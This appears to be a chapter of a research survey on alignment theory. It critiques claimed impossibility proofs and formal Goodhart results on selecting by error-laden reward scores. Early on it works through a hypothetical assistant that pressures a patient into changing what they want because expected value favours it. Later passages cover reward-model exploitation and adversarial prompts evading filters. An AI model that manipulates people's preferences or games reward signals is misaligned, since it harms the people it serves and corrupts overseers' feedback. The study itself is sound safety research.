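Ambiguity about what people want becomes more dangerous when an AI system can influence the people it learns from. Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a second button. The switch may coerce an agent that wants to press the first button, free one that always wanted to press the second, or change what the agent wants. Even someone who knows the agent's complete program can't tell which description is right without a further assumption.

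A learner that is almost sure of the right answer can still go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that maximizes expected reward may act on an unlikely explanation if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose an assistant could pressure a patient into wanting something very easy to provide. The assistant is 99% sure that the pressure would not change what the patient really wants. Leaving the patient alone is worth 10, while applying the pressure is worth 9.95 if those wants stay the same and 100 if they change. The expected value of the pressure is 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.85, which is more than 10, so the assistant applies it.

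The assumptions people share may be least reliable in such cases. *Is my result wrong?* warns that people interpret one another well only in typical situations, and that their ways of doing so already differ somewhat between cultures. Americans, for instance, tend to explain an action by the person's character, while Indians give more weight to the circumstances. Most people would agree that a patient who sets an alarm for the evening pill wants to take it. They have much less practice at judging what someone wants after an AI system has spent years shaping that person's choices, and a model trained on human writing will have few examples of such judgments.

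## Impossibility claims from rarity, worst cases and unrelated errors

Some writers argue that alignment is impossible because safe systems are extremely rare among all possible systems. Jasper Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility", drawn from geometry, computational complexity, statistics, information theory and training dynamics. Yao holds that any one of them would be enough to show that alignment is impossible.

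### What it costs to select a safe policy

Yao's simplest argument is based on counting policies. Suppose a policy replies to each of 1,000 inputs with 0, which is safe, or 1, which is unsafe. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such policies, and only the one that always replies with 0 is perfectly safe. If all the policies are equally likely, that one has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and selecting it takes 1,000 bits of information.

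The number of bits needed to select a safe policy depends entirely on the prior. As with pointing to a concept, selecting a group with prior probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If pretraining gives safe policies a probability of one in a thousand, selecting one takes about 10 bits. Yao uses a uniform prior, which ignores training. The no-free-lunch theorem uses the same prior, and both therefore assume that **a policy's reply to one input is independent of its replies to all the others**. A language model's replies are not independent in this way, since a model that declines to help with a poisoning will usually decline again when the request is reworded.

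The uniform prior looks even less suitable because the policy Yao counts as safe, "always reply with 0", has one of the shortest descriptions of any policy. A learner that prefers simple rules would favour it from the start. The count also assumes that only one policy is safe. If each of 1,000 inputs has 100 possible replies, and 99 of them are safe, about one policy in 23,000 is safe on every input, even under a uniform prior, and selecting one takes less than 15 bits.

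Yao also drew 50,000 simple linear policies at random and found that 0.372% of them had a hazard probability below 1%. Yao presents this as evidence of extreme rarity, but selecting one of these low-hazard policies would take only about 8 bits of information, and none of the sampled policies had been trained.

None of this shows that alignment needs little feedback. Nobody has measured what probability pretraining gives to safe policies, and the figure of one in a thousand is only an illustration. The feedback also has to distinguish safe policies from unsafe ones, and raters who can't tell them apart can't provide that information.

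### Why zero volume doesn't mean zero chance

Yao's geometric theorem is stronger. Yao claims that robustly safe networks have "measure zero", meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible parameters, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. Yao concludes that finding one by sampling would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts for a network with a million parameters.

The proof doesn't work. It assumes, for contradiction, that the safe networks have volume, so there must be a safe network whose close neighbours are nearly all safe too. It then treats one unsafe neighbour as a contradiction, but "nearly all" allows exceptions. Even that unsafe neighbour may not exist. Yao calls a network robustly safe if its safety margin is at least ε, and the margin changes continuously with the parameters. A network with a margin of 2ε therefore stays safe under every sufficiently small change, so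 the safe networks around it fill a small ball, which has volume. A network that refuses every request by a wide margin would be an example, although it would be useless.

Even a correct proof that safe networks have measure zero wouldn't show that training can't find one. Computers store each parameter to a limited number of digits, so they can represent only finitely many networks of a given size. A finite set of points has measure zero, so every network anyone has trained belongs to a set of measure zero. Yao also has a theorem that training paths almost never meet the safe set, but one of its axioms is that paths starting outside the set almost never enter it.

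Yao then extends the result from perfectly safe policies to policies with a small error rate. In doing so, Yao treats the policies that meet a loose error limit as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true. If the extension were valid, it would also apply to a limit of 100%, which every policy meets, so the set of all policies would have measure zero.

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) also argues from what a "randomly chosen network" would do. It cites a theorem by Hassler Whitney as proof that typical functions have catastrophic points almost everywhere. But the theorem describes the singularities of typical smooth maps. For maps of the plane, these are folds along curves and isolated cusps, so most points are not singular.

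### Zero prior probability and incompressible rules

*The Alignment Trap* also contains a theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits a learned model's error by how far training has moved the model from its prior. It has two assumptions:

1. Perfectly safe policies have a prior probability of zero.
2. Every other policy has at least some minimum risk.

A learner that stays within a finite Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prior can't give positive probability to anything the prior ruled out. It can therefore choose only from the remaining policies, so its risk is at least the minimum risk among them.

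The deduction is valid, but the first assumption relies on the counting and geometric arguments, and the second conflicts with the rest of the paper. Yao assumes elsewhere that the error rate varies continuously with the parameters. So if a perfectly safe network exists, networks with close enough parameters have risks arbitrarily close to zero, and no minimum above zero applies to them.

The theorem also misuses PAC-Bayes theory, which gives upper bounds on error. When a learner outputs a single network, the divergence from a continuous prior is infinite, whether or not the network is safe. The bound then guarantees nothing, but this doesn't show that the network is bad.

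According to Yao's information-theoretic theorem, the rules of safe behaviour contain more incompressible information than any feasible network can store. The paper only sketches a proof, which assumes that **the rules, such as laws and cultural taboos, are largely independent of one another**. It gives no figure for either quantity, and the rules could easily fit. A million unrelated rules of 1,000 bits each would take up 125 megabytes, while a network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes. Not all of that space is usable for rules, but real laws overlap, and a model can look up a law it hasn't memorized. Yao also writes that safety is "a highly compressible concept and thus rare", which contradicts this theorem.

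The statistical argument about rare disasters is that a learner needs about 3 million independent observations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event. This is correct if the learner can learn about a disaster only by seeing it happen. But a model trained on a pharmacology textbook can predict that two drugs are fatal together without any record of a patient who took both.

### What an infinite alignment dimension rules out

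*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) proves a much more careful impossibility result. In its setup, a reward function marks every reply to a prompt as good or bad, and the learner knows only that the true function belongs to some class. An existing model writes k replies to each prompt, and each reply has at least a fixed chance of being good. The learner sees m prompts with every reply correctly marked, then has to pick a good reply to a new prompt.

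Whether this is possible depends on the class's "alignment dimension", the largest number of reply pairs, each with its prompt, that the class can shatter. A class shatters a set of pairs if, for every way of choosing one reply from each pair, it contains a reward function that marks exactly the chosen replies as good. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. The number of training prompts needed then grows roughly in proportion to the dimension.

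The proof of impossibility runs as follows:

1. Fix any learner, any number of training prompts m and any number of replies k.
2. Take at least 4mk² shattered pairs, and toss a fair coin for each to decide which reply is good.
3. The training data contain at most mk replies, so they reveal the result for at most mk pairs.
4. With probability at least 3/4, all the replies to a new prompt come from pairs that the training data didn't cover.
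5. The learner's choice is then wrong half the time, so its average error is at least 3/8.

With ten training prompts and five replies to each, 1,000 pairs are enough. The training data cover at most 50 of them.

Since the error is at least 3/8 on average over the coin tosses, at least one pattern of results gives this learner an error that high. If the alignment dimension is infinite, the same construction works for every m and k, so no amount of training data can guarantee success for the whole class. All the labels are correct, so this result does not depend on flawed feedback.

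The fifth step requires that **the coin tosses for unseen pairs are independent of the training data and of the learner**. This holds in the proof because the learner is fixed before the coins are tossed. For a language model, people's preferences came first and influenced the text it learned from. The theorem shows that every learner fails for some reward function in the class. It does not show that a particular pretrained model fails for the one people have, and it gives no reason to expect that the model succeeds.

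The alignment dimension depends on which class someone chooses to analyse. If all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of preferences over 1,000 pairs are possible, the dimension is 1,000. If prior knowledge leaves only one pattern and its exact opposite, as in the example of two groups and a hundred poor labels, the dimension is 1.

The theory also shows that choosing well can take much less information than judging everything correctly. In one example, every prompt has two possible replies. The first is always good, and the second may or may not be, with no connection between prompts. A learner could not work out from a finite sample which second replies are good. But it can choose well without any training data, by picking the first reply if the existing model has written it at least once and the second otherwise. In the latter case, all the model's replies are the same, so the learner's choice is good if any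 of them is.

### Checking every possible system

Undecidability results are another kind of worst-case argument. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Some writers infer that nobody can verify that an AI is safe. Yao makes a related argument about computing time. Yao proves that checking whether an arbitrary policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete, so no known fast method always works.

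These results don't assume that feedback is independent of prior knowledge, and they would apply even to a learner that knew exactly what people want. But they concern a checker that must handle every possible system, whereas developers can choose which system to build. No program can decide whether every program eventually stops, but a program that counts to ten clearly does. Developers could in principle build only systems that come with a proof of safe behaviour that a computer can check, as it can check Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model.

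Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the filters that block harmful prompts, and concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The proof doesn't establish this, because the truth it shows no filter can verify is about program length. That truth is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than some number n, which has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that accepts only 100 harmless questions, word for word, would block every adversarial prompt. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep searching for new attacks and updating the filters, is sensible even without the theorem.

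### Selecting for a score that contains errors

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Mathematical versions treat a score U as the sum of the true value V and an error X:

U = V + X.

Suppose a developer keeps only outputs that score at least t. If **the error is independent of the true value**, Bayes' rule makes the density of true values among these outputs proportional to

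p(v) × P(X ≥ t − v).

The second factor is the chance that the error is large enough to make up the difference between the true value and the threshold. Its effect depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

For example, suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the threshold is 10. If errors have the same distribution, an output with a true value of 2 is about 80 million times as likely to reach the threshold as one with a true value of 0. If errors are instead heavy-tailed and exceed any x above 1 with probability 1/x³, the better output is about twice as likely to reach the threshold. At a threshold of 100, it is about 6% more likely to do so.

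| Minimum score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

When feedback has heavy-tailed errors, selecting mildly for high scores raises the average true value of the outputs. But extreme selection picks outputs for their errors, so their average true value falls back to that of outputs chosen at random.

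*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both patterns in general. If the tail of the error is lighter than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the average true value returns to its level before selection. Both theorems require the error to be independent of the true value.

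They also examine the penalty that RLHF usually places on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, which is meant to limit how much training changes the model. With heavy-tailed errors, this penalty may not help. In the example, errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A model that produces them once in 10,000 outputs raises its average score by about 100 or more, but its average true value stays the same and its divergence from the original is less than 0.005 bits.

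Real reward models may not have such errors. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that scored unusually high on one of the models. Using the best example in 1% of outputs would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a divergence of about 19 bits. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores.

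Light tails are puzzling, though, because earlier experiments found that training too hard against a reward model lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen when errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the true value.

### When the error depends on the true value

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, remove the independence assumption for two families of distributions. In the first, the true value and the error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if worse outputs tend to receive more generous errors. For a high threshold t, the average true value of the selected outputs is approximately

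t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The fraction is a + c, the covariance of the true value with the score, divided by the variance of the score. It gives the gain in true value for each additional point of score.

| Variance of true value | Variance of error | Covariance | Gain in true value per point of score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.25 |
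| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

A negative covariance between true values and errors helps when true values vary more than errors, because an output has to be even better to score highly despite its errors. If errors vary more, the same covariance can reverse the effect of selection, so that a higher score means a worse output.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect when both tails are light. This holds under their stated condition that true values vary more than errors. The last row of the table doesn't meet that condition, and selection does active harm there even though both tails are light.

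The second family has heavy-tailed errors that are largest for the worst outputs. True values are never negative and average 1. In one version, errors exceed any x above 1 with probability 1/x². If these errors were independent of the true value, outputs that score at least 100 would have an average true value of about 1, so selecting them would neither help nor harm. Because the largest errors fall on the worst outputs, the average is instead about 0.0001. In this family, a lighter tail makes the average true value of the selected outputs fall faster as the threshold rises, whereas the independent case might lead one to expect the opposite.

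Such harm can occur even when the errors average zero at every level of true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct errors with a mean of zero and the same variance at every level, but with heavier tails for worse outputs. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs falls without limit. A developer who checked only the mean and variance of raters' errors would not detect the problem.

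Dependence can also limit the benefit of selection without reversing it. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The score is exact for outputs with a true value below −1 or above 1, and has normally distributed errors with variance 4 for outputs between those values. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the outputs scored with error. The average true value of the selected outputs approaches 1, because selection still favours higher true values within that group. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give the limit as 0, but the average stops rising in either case.

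El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose user comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The score used to choose the system underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the true value, but the system with the highest score had a true value of 986, while the best candidate had a true value of 56,539. The researchers say that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

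All these results are about selecting outputs by a fixed score. A learner with prior knowledge can instead estimate each output's true value from the score and everything else it knows, then select by that estimate. If its probabilities are accurate, the outputs with an estimate of at least t have an average true value of at least t. This holds however heavy the tails are and however the errors depend on the true value. In the heavy-tailed example, such a learner would treat a score of 100 as almost certainly an error and prefer an output with a moderate score. This correction is similar to moving a noisy rater's scores towards the average, and it requires an accurate model of the errors at extreme scores, where developers usually have the fewest checked examples.
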